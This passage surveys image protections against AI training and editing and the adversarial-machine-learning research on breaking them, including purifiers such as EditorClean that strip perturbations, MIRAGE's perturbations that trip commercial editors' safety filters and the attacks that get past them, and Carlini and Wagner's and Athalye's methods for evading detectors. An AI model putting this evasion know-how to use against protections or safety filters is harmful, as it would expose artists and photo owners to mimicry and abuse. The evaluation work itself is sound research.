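For a developer, the cost to consider is that of the cheapest response. Let $D$ be the expected damage from training on protected pictures as they are, $K_{\text{drop}}$ the cost of finding and dropping them, $K_{\text{clean}}$ the cost of finding and cleaning them, and $L$ the extra cost of licensing pictures instead of scraping them. Nightshade gives the developer a financial reason to license only if

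$$\min(D,\ K_{\text{drop}},\ K_{\text{clean}})>L.$$

Before LightShed, $D$ could be large. Shan and colleagues point out that a developer who discovers poison in a finished model can do little except revert to an older version, which wastes the training run. A reliable detector makes $D$ almost irrelevant, because the developer can pick one of the other two.

A rough estimate shows how low these costs could be. According to Shan and colleagues, training the first version of Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours of computing on graphics cards and cost $600,000, or $4 an hour. Suppose a detector needs a twentieth of a second per picture. At the same hourly rate, checking 600 million pictures would take about 8,300 hours and cost about $33,000, under 6% of the cost of training. Licensing the same pictures at one cent each would cost $6 million. The twentieth of a second is a guess, but checking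 would have to take 180 times as long to cost as much as licensing.

Detection also makes slower methods of removal affordable. Hönig and colleagues needed 217 seconds per picture for Noisy Upscaling. At that speed and the same hourly price, processing 600 million pictures would cost about $145 million. If a detector first picked out the 600,000 protected ones, processing them would cost about $145,000.

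Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks that take about the same effort however many victims there are from attacks that take effort for each victim. Attackers who must work on each victim separately can pursue only unusually valuable ones, so they ignore nearly everyone else. A protection that forced a developer's staff to spend even a minute on each picture would put most artists out of reach, because no single picture is worth that much to a general model. Nightshade doesn't force this, because once someone has built the detector, each picture takes only a little computing time. The artist needs more computing time than that, a minute and a half for each picture.

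Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, add that a mass attacker faces everyone's combined precautions. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs more than the accounts are worth. Nightshade similarly depends on combined use, because an illustrator with twenty protected pictures can hardly affect a large model alone, though thousands of illustrators together might. The deterrent effect would also protect artists who never used the tool, so each individual has little reason to use it.

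Artists' combined poisoning would be more effective if they coordinated. Nightshade works well because all the poisoned pictures of a dog push the model toward the same target concept, and artists who chose different targets would probably weaken each other's effect. Shan and colleagues suggest that companies could agree on which concepts to poison, with Disney poisoning "Cinderella" and working with others on "Mermaid". But a large coordinated campaign would give developers more reason to build a detector.

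The deterrent is most credible against smaller developers. Shan and colleagues observe that several large companies have promised to respect requests not to scrape, while small ones have no incentive to. A small firm that updates an open model with 100,000 scraped pictures closely resembles the firm in their experiments, and may not have the staff to build a detector. It also can't just download LightShed, because the project page offers the code only on request and only for research. This protection would end if someone published a detector that anyone could run.

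### What developers do with protected pictures

A company that cleans protected pictures has good reason not to say so, since announcing it would invite lawsuits and bad publicity. Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI all heard about Nightshade before it was published. None of them appears to have said publicly whether it drops such pictures, cleans them or does nothing about them.

As of December 2026, there also seems to be no published evidence that Nightshade has damaged a commercial generator. All the successful attacks by Shan and colleagues were on models they had trained or updated themselves. Too few poisoned pictures may have reached commercial training data to cause visible damage, or the developers may have filtered them out. A company might also have noticed damage in its own tests and gone back to an older model before the public saw anything. Artists would be glad of some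 of these explanations and angry about others, but outsiders can't tell which of them are true.

An artist could learn a little more by publishing work in a distinctive style under a new name, treating every picture with Nightshade, and putting the name in every caption. If a later generator could imitate the style when given only the name, its developer must have trained on the pictures, and either cleaned them or used a model that the poison did not affect. A failure to imitate the style would show much less, because generators also fail to learn the styles of most artists who have only a few pictures online.

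## Protecting photos from AI editing

AI editing needs only one picture and no training, unlike style mimicry and mass collection, which both involve training a model on someone's pictures. Someone can upload a stranger's photo to an editing program, type an instruction such as "put these two men at a wedding", and have a convincing fake within a minute.

### How PhotoGuard disrupts an editor

Many protections against AI editing follow PhotoGuard, which Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues at MIT described in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023). Its design is based on how a diffusion model edits a picture. The model starts from the photo's compressed code, produced by the encoder $\mathcal{E}$, rather than from pure noise. It adds noise to this code and then removes the noise, guided by the instruction. The user can also mark areas to leave unchanged, typically faces.

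PhotoGuard can interfere at the start of this process or at the end. The simpler version targets the encoder, and looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-z_{\text{grey}}\|_2^2,$$

where $z_{\text{grey}}$ is the code of a plain grey picture. The photo looks normal to people, but the editor starts from a code that contains little of it. It still follows the instruction, so the wedding request produces two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws. The stronger version makes the finished edit, rather than the code, come out grey. In the same example the suits disappeared too. Computing this perturbation means working back through the whole denoising process, which needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics card had, so Salman and colleagues worked back through only a few steps.

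Both versions compute the perturbation using a particular model, and Salman and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5. The perturbation consists of the pixel changes that affect this model most. Other changes strongly affect an editing model with a different encoder, so the effects of this perturbation may largely cancel out in that model, as the effects of random changes did in the toy model of a weighted sum.

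Researchers usually judge these protections with two measures. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) compares two pictures pixel by pixel. If MSE is the average squared difference between their values, on a scale from 0 to 255, then

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

At 20 decibels, the typical difference is 10% of the range from black to white, and at 14 decibels it is 20%. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two sets of pictures. A network converts each picture into a list of features, and FID measures how much the two sets differ in the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of those features:

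$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

Researchers usually compare edits of protected photos with the same edits of the unprotected originals. A low PSNR and a high FID mean that the protection changed the edited images a lot.

Over 60 edits, PhotoGuard's encoder version gave an FID of 131 and the stronger version gave 168. Random noise of the same strength gave 83, even though edits of the noised photos looked almost the same as edits of the originals. Small samples inflate FID, so values from different experiments aren't comparable.

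The experiment also favoured the protection through its choice of the random starting noise, which affects an editor's output. Salman and colleagues first searched for noise that gave a realistic edit of the unprotected photo, then reused it on the protected one. This isolates the effect of the perturbation, but a real attacker can keep rerunning the editor until it produces something usable. The test doesn't show how many extra attempts an attacker would need against PhotoGuard, and its makers' aim of "raising the cost" depends on that number.

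Salman and colleagues warned that cropping, filters or rotation might disable the perturbation, and that it might not work on later models. They wanted the companies that build editors to solve the problem of later models by offering a protection service and training each new model to keep reacting to the old perturbations. The defender would then also make the attacker's tool, so it would no longer have to guess which model comes next.

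### Six protections in three settings

Zhao and colleagues measured how well protections of this kind work without such help. They tested PhotoGuard, Mist (one of the tools in the study of ten artists) and four others: AdvDM and SDS, which disturb the model's estimates of the noise, and DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint, which are designed for edits that repaint a marked area. The test used 42 photos, 32 of them of celebrities. Each photo had ten instructions and five choices of area to repaint, for a total of 2,100 editing tasks.

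All the perturbations were computed for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Zhao and colleagues consider their strength the upper limit of realistic use because the changes are visible. The attacker edits the photo with the same model, edits it with Stable Diffusion 2.0, or processes it before editing. This processing includes JPEG compression and EditorClean, a purifier that Zhao and colleagues built from FLUX, an image model designed differently from Stable Diffusion. They trained EditorClean on about 2,000 public images with random noise added, so it had never processed a protected picture before the test. Training took four hours on one consumer graphics card, and cleaning a photo takes about a minute.

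Each cell gives PSNR in decibels and then FID.

| | Same editor | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | JPEG, same editor | EditorClean, same editor | EditorClean, Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 14.7 / 70 | 14.2 / 67 | 16.4 / 47 | 17.5 / 34 | 17.2 / 31 |
| Mist | 14.6 / 72 | 14.2 / 68 | 16.3 / 47 | 17.9 / 30 | 17.5 / 28 |
| AdvDM | 15.7 / 60 | 15.1 / 56 | 16.3 / 50 | 18.5 / 25 | 18.3 / 23 |
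| SDS | 16.0 / 43 | 15.7 / 41 | 17.0 / 39 | 19.1 / 22 | 18.9 / 21 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.2 / 53 | 15.3 / 46 | 18.4 / 29 | 19.3 / 20 | 19.1 / 19 |
| AdvPaint | 13.8 / 79 | 13.9 / 67 | 16.9 / 38 | 19.4 / 21 | 19.0 / 20 |
| No protection | no difference | no difference | 22.2 / 14 | 19.6 / 19 | 19.3 / 19 |

The bottom row shows the effect of processing on unprotected photos. After EditorClean, edits of these photos have an FID of 19 compared with edits of the untouched originals, so only the FID above that level comes from the protection. Subtracting the bottom row from a protection's FID and dividing by its FID in the "same editor" column gives roughly the share of its original effect that remains.

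| | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | JPEG | EditorClean | EditorClean, Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 97% | 47% | 21% | 18% |
| Mist | 95% | 46% | 15% | 13% |
| AdvDM | 93% | 59% | 9% | 7% |
| SDS | 96% | 58% | 7% | 5% |
| DiffusionGuard | 86% | 27% | 1% | 1% |
| AdvPaint | 86% | 30% | 2% | 2% |

FID isn't a linear scale, so these shares are useful only for comparing cells with each other. They don't measure the fraction of attempts stopped.

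Switching the editor to Stable Diffusion 2.0 barely weakened the protections. By PSNR, four of the six changed the edits slightly more on 2.0 than on the model they were computed for. The two versions belong to the same family, so the mismatch is mild, and the result doesn't support Zhao and colleagues' broader claim that protections work only when the editor matches the surrogate.

JPEG compression removed between 41% and 73% of the protections' effect. Many websites compress photos on upload, so a photo may lose some of its protection even if no attacker tries to remove it. EditorClean removed nearly all the effect of four protections and most of the effect of PhotoGuard and Mist. A version adjusted to these two lowered their FIDs further, to about 26. When Zhao and colleagues halved the strength of the perturbations to make them less visible, almost no protection remained after EditorClean.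 Edits then had FIDs of 19.3 to 20.5 for all six protections, compared with 19.3 for unprotected photos.

PSNR and FID are imperfect measures of protection because they record how far an edit differs from the one the attacker would otherwise have got, while the attacker would accept any convincing fake. Zhao and colleagues also scored the edits with ImageReward, a model trained on people's preferences that gives higher scores to pictures that follow the instruction and have few flaws. On the matching editor, edits of unprotected photos scored about 0.11. PhotoGuard lowered this to −0.25 and DiffusionGuard to −0.46, but SDS only to −0.03 and AdvDM to 0.03. AdvDM thus changes edits a great deal without making them much worse. After EditorClean, the scores for all six protections were between 0.02 and 0.13, close to the 0.06 for unprotected photos cleaned the same way.

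A second purifier shows that the perturbations depend closely on one encoder. Zhao and colleagues retrained the encoder in the attacker's editor for an hour so that it gave noisy photos the same codes as clean ones, without changing the rest of the editor. The FID for photos protected by PhotoGuard fell from 70 to 34, compared with 27 for unprotected photos with the same encoder.

Knowing about a protection didn't always help the attacker, though. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, using IMPRESS, which Cao and colleagues developed against Glaze, gave worse edits than doing nothing for five of the six protections. With PhotoGuard, it raised FID from 70 to 82.

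### Beating a protection by accident

Most people who edit photos with AI use a chatbot or a phone app rather than running Stable Diffusion at home, and the editors in those products have changed completely since 2023. Zhao and colleagues uploaded pictures protected against Stable Diffusion 1.5 to five newer editors, including ChatGPT and Gemini. They report that all five edited the pictures about as well as unprotected ones, but they show only two example pictures and give no numbers.

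In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report results for three commercial editors. They protected 148 photos with four existing methods, using a recent open model as the surrogate, and used another AI model to judge whether each edit had failed.

| | GPT-Image | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, stronger version | 7% | 11% | 2% |
| PhotoGuard, encoder version | 13% | 5% | 2% |
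| TDAE | 14% | 12% | 7% |
| BlurGuard | 10% | 9% | 2% |

TDAE was designed to carry over to other models. Even these low rates probably overstate how well the protections work. The judge counted an edit as failed if it had any of several faults, and commercial editors sometimes misread instructions for unprotected photos too. Nasery and colleagues give no failure rate for unprotected photos, so the perturbations could have had almost no effect.

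The people in this test uploaded a photo and typed a request, without trying to defeat the protection, and succeeded about nine times in ten or more. Editing the same photo with the open model it was protected against produces a damaged picture. A Gemini subscriber who has never heard of PhotoGuard is therefore better off than an expert on it who has only that open model. The expert could switch to Gemini too, but the better tool was enough here without any expertise. A test on "unaware attackers" means little unless the editor is specified, and its results go out of date when the popular apps change their models.

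The photo may also stay unprotected afterwards. If a perturbation fails to carry over to another image classifier, the classifier gives the right answer and the picture is unchanged. But a generative editor redraws the picture, and Zhao and colleagues point out that this tends to erase a perturbation that fails to stop the edit, which they call "purify once, edit freely". If a friend brightens the sky in a protected holiday photo with a phone app and posts the result, that copy may have no working protection against any editor, including the one the owner had prepared for.

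Perturbations can still disrupt newer editors when they are computed for those editors. Zhao and colleagues recomputed PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist for Step1X-Edit, a more recent open editor, and all three badly distorted its output. EditorClean then roughly halved their FIDs, from 118–126 to 52–57. But a photo's owner needs access to the model to compute the perturbation, which rules out the commercial editors, and can prepare the photo only once.

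### General image models as removal tools

EditorClean took some expertise to build, and *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* examines whether an attacker needs any. The researchers, most of them at Virginia Tech, asked ordinary image models to clean up protected pictures, without adapting the models to any protection. They ran eight case studies on six schemes. UnGANable is meant to stop people from manipulating photos of faces, and SIREN marks pictures so that an artist can later prove someone trained a model on them. PRC, VINE and Tree-Ring are invisible watermarks. Three of the case studies tested the sixth scheme, Mist.

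The table shows the share of pictures that each scheme still protected after cleaning, for the image model that best combined removing the protection with preserving picture quality.

| | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 100% | 2% |
| UnGANable | 100% | 22% |
| PRC | 100% | 26% |
| Tree-Ring | 100% | 68% |
| VINE | 100% | 88% |

UnGANable's protection rate starts at 100% because the researchers kept only the faces it had protected successfully. Simple smoothing, which any photo program offers, defeated it on 63% of them. More capable image models generally removed more of the protection. The researchers gave GPT-4o some of the pictures on which an open model had failed to remove the PRC watermark, and the estimated detection rate fell from 26% to 6%.

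The results for Mist are harder to interpret. In one test, a generator was trained on protected Van Gogh paintings, and a classifier then guessed the artist of its imitations. Cleaning the paintings raised the share of imitations with Van Gogh among the top three guesses from 1% to 75%, compared with 48% for a purpose-built removal method. But Van Gogh was the top guess for only 4%, and without a figure for unprotected paintings, it is unclear how much of the generator's ability to imitate him was restored. In a separate test with cat pictures, 15 raters compared the output of generators trained on unprotected and protected pictures. They showed no significant preference against Mist even when nobody had tried to remove it, so there was little protection to remove in that test. The test was more useful for comparing removal tools, as pictures cleaned by GPT-4o led to clearly better results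 than those cleaned by Noisy Upscaling or LightShed.

VINE survived the general models best. Its designers put the watermark into the broad, slowly varying patterns of a picture because they expected AI editing to disturb mostly fine detail. The best of the general models lowered detection only from 100% to 88%, and every other removal method in the comparison did worse. The researchers then noticed that VINE's changes were concentrated along the edges of the picture. They cropped away 0.7% of it, less than two pixels from each side of a picture 512 pixels wide, and detection fell to 7%.

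VINE withstood a model with 12 billion parameters but failed when someone trimmed the photo. A ranking of attackers by skill or computing power would have put that person last, and they needn't even know that watermarks exist. This version of VINE failed because it depended on a few rows of pixels that people often crop out anyway. The failure doesn't refute the idea behind VINE, and the researchers still recommend slowly varying patterns as a direction for new protections.

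The same researchers tried to build protections that would withstand their attack. They included an image model in the computation of the perturbation, so that each step had to improve the protection that remained after cleaning. With UnGANable, cleaning still defeated the protection on 83% of the 17 faces they tested. With SIREN, detection after cleaning fell to zero, the same as without the change. In both cases the computation soon stopped making progress. This is evidence that the obvious countermeasure fails, but two attempts, one on only 17 faces, don't prove that every countermeasure would.

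### Perturbations designed to survive cleaning

Two other groups had already looked for perturbations that cleaning would not remove. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *BlurGuard*, argue that their predecessors had aimed at the wrong target. Earlier designers made perturbations hard for people to see. A purifier doesn't depend on human eyesight, and moves a picture towards what natural pictures are statistically like. In natural pictures, fine detail is much weaker than broad shapes, by a fairly regular law, and most protective perturbations add too much fine detail to fit it. Kim and colleagues write the defender's problem roughly as

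$$\min_{\hat x\,\text{near}\,x}\ L_{\text{adv}}\big(\mathrm{purify}(\hat x)\big),\qquad \mathrm{purify}(\hat x)=\arg\max_{y\,\text{near}\,\hat x}\ \log p_{\text{data}}(y),$$

where $p_{\text{data}}(y)$ is the probability of $y$ as a natural picture, and a low $L_{\text{adv}}$ means that the editor does badly. If the original photo is more natural than the protected one, a perfect purifier can find its way back to it. The protected photo has to be at least as natural as the original.

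BlurGuard approximates this by blurring the perturbation but not the photo. It divides the picture into regions such as sky, hair and skin, and adjusts the blur in each until the overall balance of fine and coarse detail matches the original's. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the attacker tried a range of existing purifiers on each photo and kept whichever worked best. Measured by FID, BlurGuard retained up to 93% of its effect, while the best earlier method retained 48%. This test is stricter than most because it assumes an attacker who is persistent and chooses well.

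BlurGuard still assumes an attacker who uses purifiers built for other protections. Its code is public, so someone could protect their own photos with it and train a network on the original and protected versions to remove the perturbation, as LightShed did with Nightshade. Nasery and colleagues later tested BlurGuard, with the results of 2% to 10% in the table above, but this was not an adaptive attack because nobody tried to remove the perturbation. BlurGuard failed because the commercial editors were different models from those it was designed against. Its perturbation may well be the hardest of these to remove, but someone editing a photo in an ordinary app would hardly notice any effect.

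AntiPure attacks the purifier instead. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) reasoned that an imitator who cleans the pictures before fine-tuning a generator on them needs both steps to work. They therefore compute a perturbation that makes the purifier add faint grid-like flaws, which the generator learns during fine-tuning. They tested it on fine-tuning with face photos, not on editing.

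AntiPure did slightly better than four earlier protections after the photos were thoroughly cleaned with GrIDPure, a purifier that reconstructs a picture patch by patch. On one set of celebrity photos, a face recogniser scored faces generated from AntiPure-protected photos at 0.61 for similarity to the real person, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier protection and 0.69 for unprotected, uncleaned photos. Yang and colleagues accept that the method may not hide who the person is, but claim that flaws in the generated pictures help people recognise them as fake. That would help the victim of a hoax more than someone whose harasser doesn't care about realism.

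More purification strengthened AntiPure's effect. Its FID rose from 54 after ten rounds of GrIDPure to 78 after forty, while Anti-DreamBooth's fell from 125 to 77. Some of the rise may come from the purifier alone. In Zhao and colleagues' editing tests, the same purifier gave an FID of 38 on unprotected photos and 39 on photos protected with PhotoGuard, so the purifier caused practically all the damage there. Yang and colleagues don't report what forty rounds do to an unprotected photo.

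AntiPure also assumes that the defender has the attacker's purifier and can run computations on it. Yang and colleagues leave improving its performance against unknown purifiers to later work. They recommend adding AntiPure to other protections, because it only attacks the purifier and an imitator can skip that step. They tested it on cropped and rotated photos, but not against an attacker who knew of AntiPure and chose a purifier to avoid it. EditorClean would be an obvious purifier to test in such an attack, since its design is quite different.

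### Making the editor refuse

MIRAGE, a program by Nasery and colleagues, aims to make commercial editors refuse a photo rather than to spoil the edit. These editors check each uploaded photo with a safety filter and refuse to work on forbidden material. MIRAGE perturbs an innocent photo so that the filter classifies it as sexually explicit, and the refusal doesn't depend on what the attacker asked for. The filters are secret, but they all have to recognise much the same things, so a perturbation that fools several public image-recognition models has a good chance of fooling them too. MIRAGE computes the perturbation on eight such models, which takes about 15 minutes per photo.

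GPT-Image refused to edit any of the 148 protected photos, while Grok refused 94% and Gemini 89%. Nasery and colleagues then tested increasingly strong attackers on 48 photos of people. The table gives the share of photos each service refused to edit.

| What the attacker does | GPT-Image | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads the photo as it is | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Compresses it, shrinks it or takes a screenshot | 100% | 100% | 100% |
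| Photographs it on a screen (simulated) | 92% | 83% | 88% |
| Crops and sharpens it like a social-media preview | 73% | 77% | 75% |
| Cleans it with a general image model | 56% | 65% | 78% |
| Counteracts the perturbation using similar public models | 8% | 11% | 6% |

Few studies of image protection report results for each kind of attacker, as this one does. Against someone using a phone app, MIRAGE blocks nearly everything that PhotoGuard lets through. The adaptive attacker in the last row gets past the filter most of the time, although on GPT-Image the edited face no longer looked like the same person in a further 40% of the photos. Someone who edits with an open model at home faces no filter, and MIRAGE alone does very little to stop them. PhotoGuard can work against them if the photo's owner correctly guesses which model they will use. Nasery and colleagues combined the two defences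 in one perturbation and show examples in which the commercial services refused and the open model produced poor edits, but they give no success rates for the combination.

The protection also depends on companies that never agreed to provide it. MIRAGE's success against Grok changed markedly between early and mid-June 2026, probably because of an unannounced update to the company's filter. Nasery and colleagues expect companies to tolerate false alarms, because a harmful edit hurts them more than an unnecessary refusal. That is plausible while few people use MIRAGE. If millions of holiday photos set off the filters, paying customers would complain, and a company could train its filter on MIRAGE's output.

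### When a perturbation helps the attacker

Residual protection can in principle be negative, and there is a hint of this in Zhao and colleagues' results. In their tests on Step1X-Edit, they used a standard program to score how well each edited picture matched the words of the instruction. Edits of unprotected photos scored 20.4, compared with 20.6 for photos protected with AdvDM, 20.8 with Mist and 21.3 with PhotoGuard. By this measure, all three protections made the editor follow instructions slightly better.

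This is probably because an edit is a compromise between the photo and the instruction, so a perturbation that hides part of the photo from the model gives the instruction more influence. PhotoGuard's encoder version had this effect in 2023, when the men's own clothes vanished but the wedding suits stayed. Purifiers that damage the photo had a similar effect. Every set of protected photos scored about 21.3 after GrIDPure, but 20.3 to 20.5 after EditorClean, which preserves more of the original.

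The differences are small, and Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error. The differences also don't appear in the Stable Diffusion tests, where all six protections lowered the ImageReward score. Most people who misuse a photo want the result to show a particular person, so an edit that matches the prompt but loses the face is a failure for them. The PSNR and FID results show that these edits differed substantially from edits of the clean photo. The perturbation helps only an attacker who needs the photo as a rough starting point, such as someone who wants a believable street scene and doesn't care which street, and that attacker could have generated the scene from text alone.

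MIRAGE could harm its users more directly. Owners can't edit their protected photos with these services either, unless they have kept the originals. Social networks also scan uploads for sexual material, and if their filters resemble the ones MIRAGE fools, a network could remove an ordinary family photo or suspend the account that posted it. Nasery and colleagues tested only image editors, so how often this would happen is unknown. A prospective user could test a particular network by posting an unimportant protected picture from a spare account.

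## Image-classifier defences that depend on the attacker not knowing them

A company that runs an image classifier on its own server can hide how its defence works and replace it later, which the owner of a published photo can't do with a cloak. Here the attacker alters the picture, whereas with cloaking the photo's owner does.

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences, but many worked only against attackers who didn't know about them or didn't know some detail of how they worked.

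### Defences and breaks since 2013

Two groups, led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, described adversarial examples for neural networks in 2013. Other researchers soon proposed defences. Some trained the classifier on adversarial examples until it labelled them correctly. Others cleaned each picture before classifying it, or added a detector that rejected suspicious ones.

Few of these defences lasted. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Researchers no longer regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so they tend to publish attacks on eight or more at once. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, writes that breaking a published defence typically takes a few hours and requires no new technical ideas.

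### Ten detectors and three attackers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They used MNIST (small grey pictures of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photos of ten kinds of object).

They considered three attackers. The unaware attacker uses a strong general method to fool the undefended classifier. The fully informed attacker knows everything, including the detector's parameters. The partly informed attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but doesn't have the trained detector itself, so they train a substitute on other data and hope that an attack on the substitute also works on the original.

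An informed attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector with the same picture. For several detectors, Carlini and Wagner did this by merging the two into one classifier with an extra label, number $N+1$, that means "adversarial". Let $Z_F(x)_i$ be the classifier's score for the ordinary label $i$, and let $Z_D(x)$ be the detector's score, which is positive when it suspects an attack. The merged scores are

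$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases}Z_F(x)_i & i\le N\\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j & i=N+1.\end{cases}$$

If the detector flags a picture, $G$ gives the extra label the highest score. The attacker then runs an ordinary attack on $G$ to find a slightly altered picture that gets a wrong label other than the extra one, and so fools both the classifier and the detector.

The table shows six of the ten detectors. The last column compares the average $L_2$ size of the change the attacker had to make with the size needed when there is no detector.

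| Detector | Unaware attacker | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "adversarial" label | Caught 98.5% on digits | Always succeeds, 10% larger change |
| Separate network that inspects the picture | Caught 98% on digits | Always succeeds, 13% larger change |
| Network that inspects the classifier's inner layers | Caught 81% on photos, with 28% false alarms | Succeeds, 34% larger change |
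| Comparison with the features of training pictures | Works on digits, fails on photos | Succeeds on digits, 86% larger change |
| Repeated classification with random parts switched off (dropout) | Caught 75% on digits, 95% on photos | Succeeds 98% of the time, 80% larger change on digits and about five times as large on photos |
| Blurring the picture first | Stopped 80% of barely successful attacks on digits | Succeeds, no larger change |

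The other four detectors did worse. The first worked on MNIST digits, but only because their border pixels are almost always black and typical attacks lighten them slightly, so an attacker could evade it by leaving the border unchanged. The second raised a false alarm on more than 90% of clean pictures. The third, a statistical test, could not distinguish a set of 100 adversarial digits from clean ones. The fourth, a classifier that used only each picture's main patterns, was easier to fool than an undefended network.

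Several detectors that hindered an unaware attacker therefore barely hindered an informed one. The partly informed attacker did nearly as well as the fully informed one. Against the extra-label detector, this attacker succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as without the detector, with changes only 4% larger. Against dropout, the attack transferred 90% of the time, or 98% with changes 15% larger. So hiding the trained parameters protected these classifiers very little. Their protection came mainly from the attacker not knowing what kind of detector was in use, which is hard to keep secret, according to Kerckhoffs's principle.

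Even when attackers don't know about the defence, the results depend on which general method they use. The detector that inspects inner layers caught 99% of attacks made with simple methods, but it did much worse against the stronger method that Carlini and Wagner used. An unaware attacker could have picked that method because it was better, just as someone imitating an artist's style might pick a better training script without having heard of Glaze.

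False alarms also make such a detector less useful. If 100 out of 10,000 pictures are adversarial, the detector that inspects inner layers would catch 81 of them. It would also flag about 2,770 clean pictures, so about 97% of its alarms would be false.

Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only detector that they had not completely broken. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples in their first informed attack. They then found that their formula suited it poorly, because the detector's score varied too much in size for the search to work. A different formula raised the attack's success rate to 98%. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have wrongly reported substantial protection against informed attackers.

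Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors from their published descriptions, because the designers had not released their code, even when asked. They found one very hard to train, and its designers' version may have been better. This matters more for the unaware attacker's results than for those of the informed attacker, who succeeded nearly every time.

A detector can also fail against an attacker who knows nothing about how it works but can see whether each attempt gets through. AmI, a later detector, rejects a picture when two networks disagree about it. Carlini (2019) fooled the undefended network, checked whether the same picture fooled both, and tried again if it didn't. This always worked eventually, after a median of 25 attempts, so the detector flagged none of the final pictures, though it flagged 9.9% of clean ones. It would have done better if each person were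 allowed only one attempt, because the first attempt with this crude method usually failed.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Most strong attacks follow the *gradient* in many small steps. The gradient measures how much a small change to each pixel value would raise the classifier's loss. Some defences appear secure because they make the gradient useless, although adversarial examples still exist.

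In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand white-box attackers but offered no certificate. Seven of them hid the gradient, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly.

A defence can hide the gradient by cleaning the picture with a step that involves rounding, such as JPEG compression. Most tiny changes to a pixel then have no effect on the result, so the gradient is zero or undefined. Write $g$ for the cleaning step and $f$ for the classifier. Since the cleaned picture $g(x)$ looks much like $x$, the attacker can run the cleaning step as normal but ignore it when calculating the gradient:

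$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\ \approx\ \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

Each step is then slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little.

Other defences alter the picture at random before classifying it, so the gradient differs every time. The attacker can calculate the gradient for many random alterations and follow the average. This requires knowing what kinds of alteration the defence makes, but not which one it will make next.

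The table compares each classifier's accuracy under its designers' own strongest attack with its accuracy under these new attacks.

| Defence | Designers' attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, including rebuilding the picture from patches of other pictures | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the picture towards a more probable one | 46% | 9% |
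| Thermometer encoding (a coarser code for each pixel), with training on adversarial examples | 80% | 30% |

Athalye and colleagues only partly broke the seventh defence, Defense-GAN, with an attack that succeeded 45% of the time. Two defences didn't hide the gradient. One, a classifier that Aleksander Mądry's group had trained on adversarial examples, kept 47% accuracy under attack, and the other, a related classifier, kept 15% under smaller changes to the images. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for either.

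Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack from about 50% to 30% at the same perturbation limit. The encoding weakened the attack that the designers used in training, so the classifier learned to resist only weak attacks. The designers' own tests had given a warning sign, because adversarial examples made for a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, reduced it only to 80%.

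Designers of two of these defences told Athalye and colleagues that they had claimed less. Xingjun Ma's group had proposed a measure for recognising adversarial examples, and said that it was not intended as a defence. However, their paper had also tried an informed attack and, when the attack failed, argued that the measure was hard to evade. The measure also missed examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, even when the attacker did not know about the measure, so a narrower claim about unaware attackers would have failed too.

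Chuan Guo's group raised a better objection. One of their methods, image quilting, rebuilds each picture from small patches of clean pictures, with some random choices. They had written that the attacker's lack of access to these choices was "particularly crucial". After the defence was broken, they said it might be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the quilting works.

The attack stayed within the white-box threat model that Athalye and colleagues applied to all nine defences, in which the attacker knows the procedure but not the random choices. Guo's reply changes the threat model by making the procedure itself secret. Guo thereby gives up the white-box claim for a narrower one, which may be true but needs its own test. An operator relying on the narrower claim would also have to show that attackers couldn't work out the quilting process from the classifier's outputs.

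For random resizing, the disagreement was instead about computing power. Its designers had called an attack that accounted for all the possible alterations "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over a random sample of the alterations, and the attack succeeded every time. They argue that a threat model should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power, because a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. This is convincing for such small differences. A defence that made an attack take ten years instead of ten seconds would still be valuable, but none of these seven slowed attacks by anything close to that.

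### AI-Guardian and its secret trigger

AI-Guardian is a defence that depends on a secret. Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2023) presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They reported that it reduced the success rate of attacks from 97.3% to 3.2%, while lowering accuracy on clean images by only 0.9% and increasing prediction time by 0.36%.

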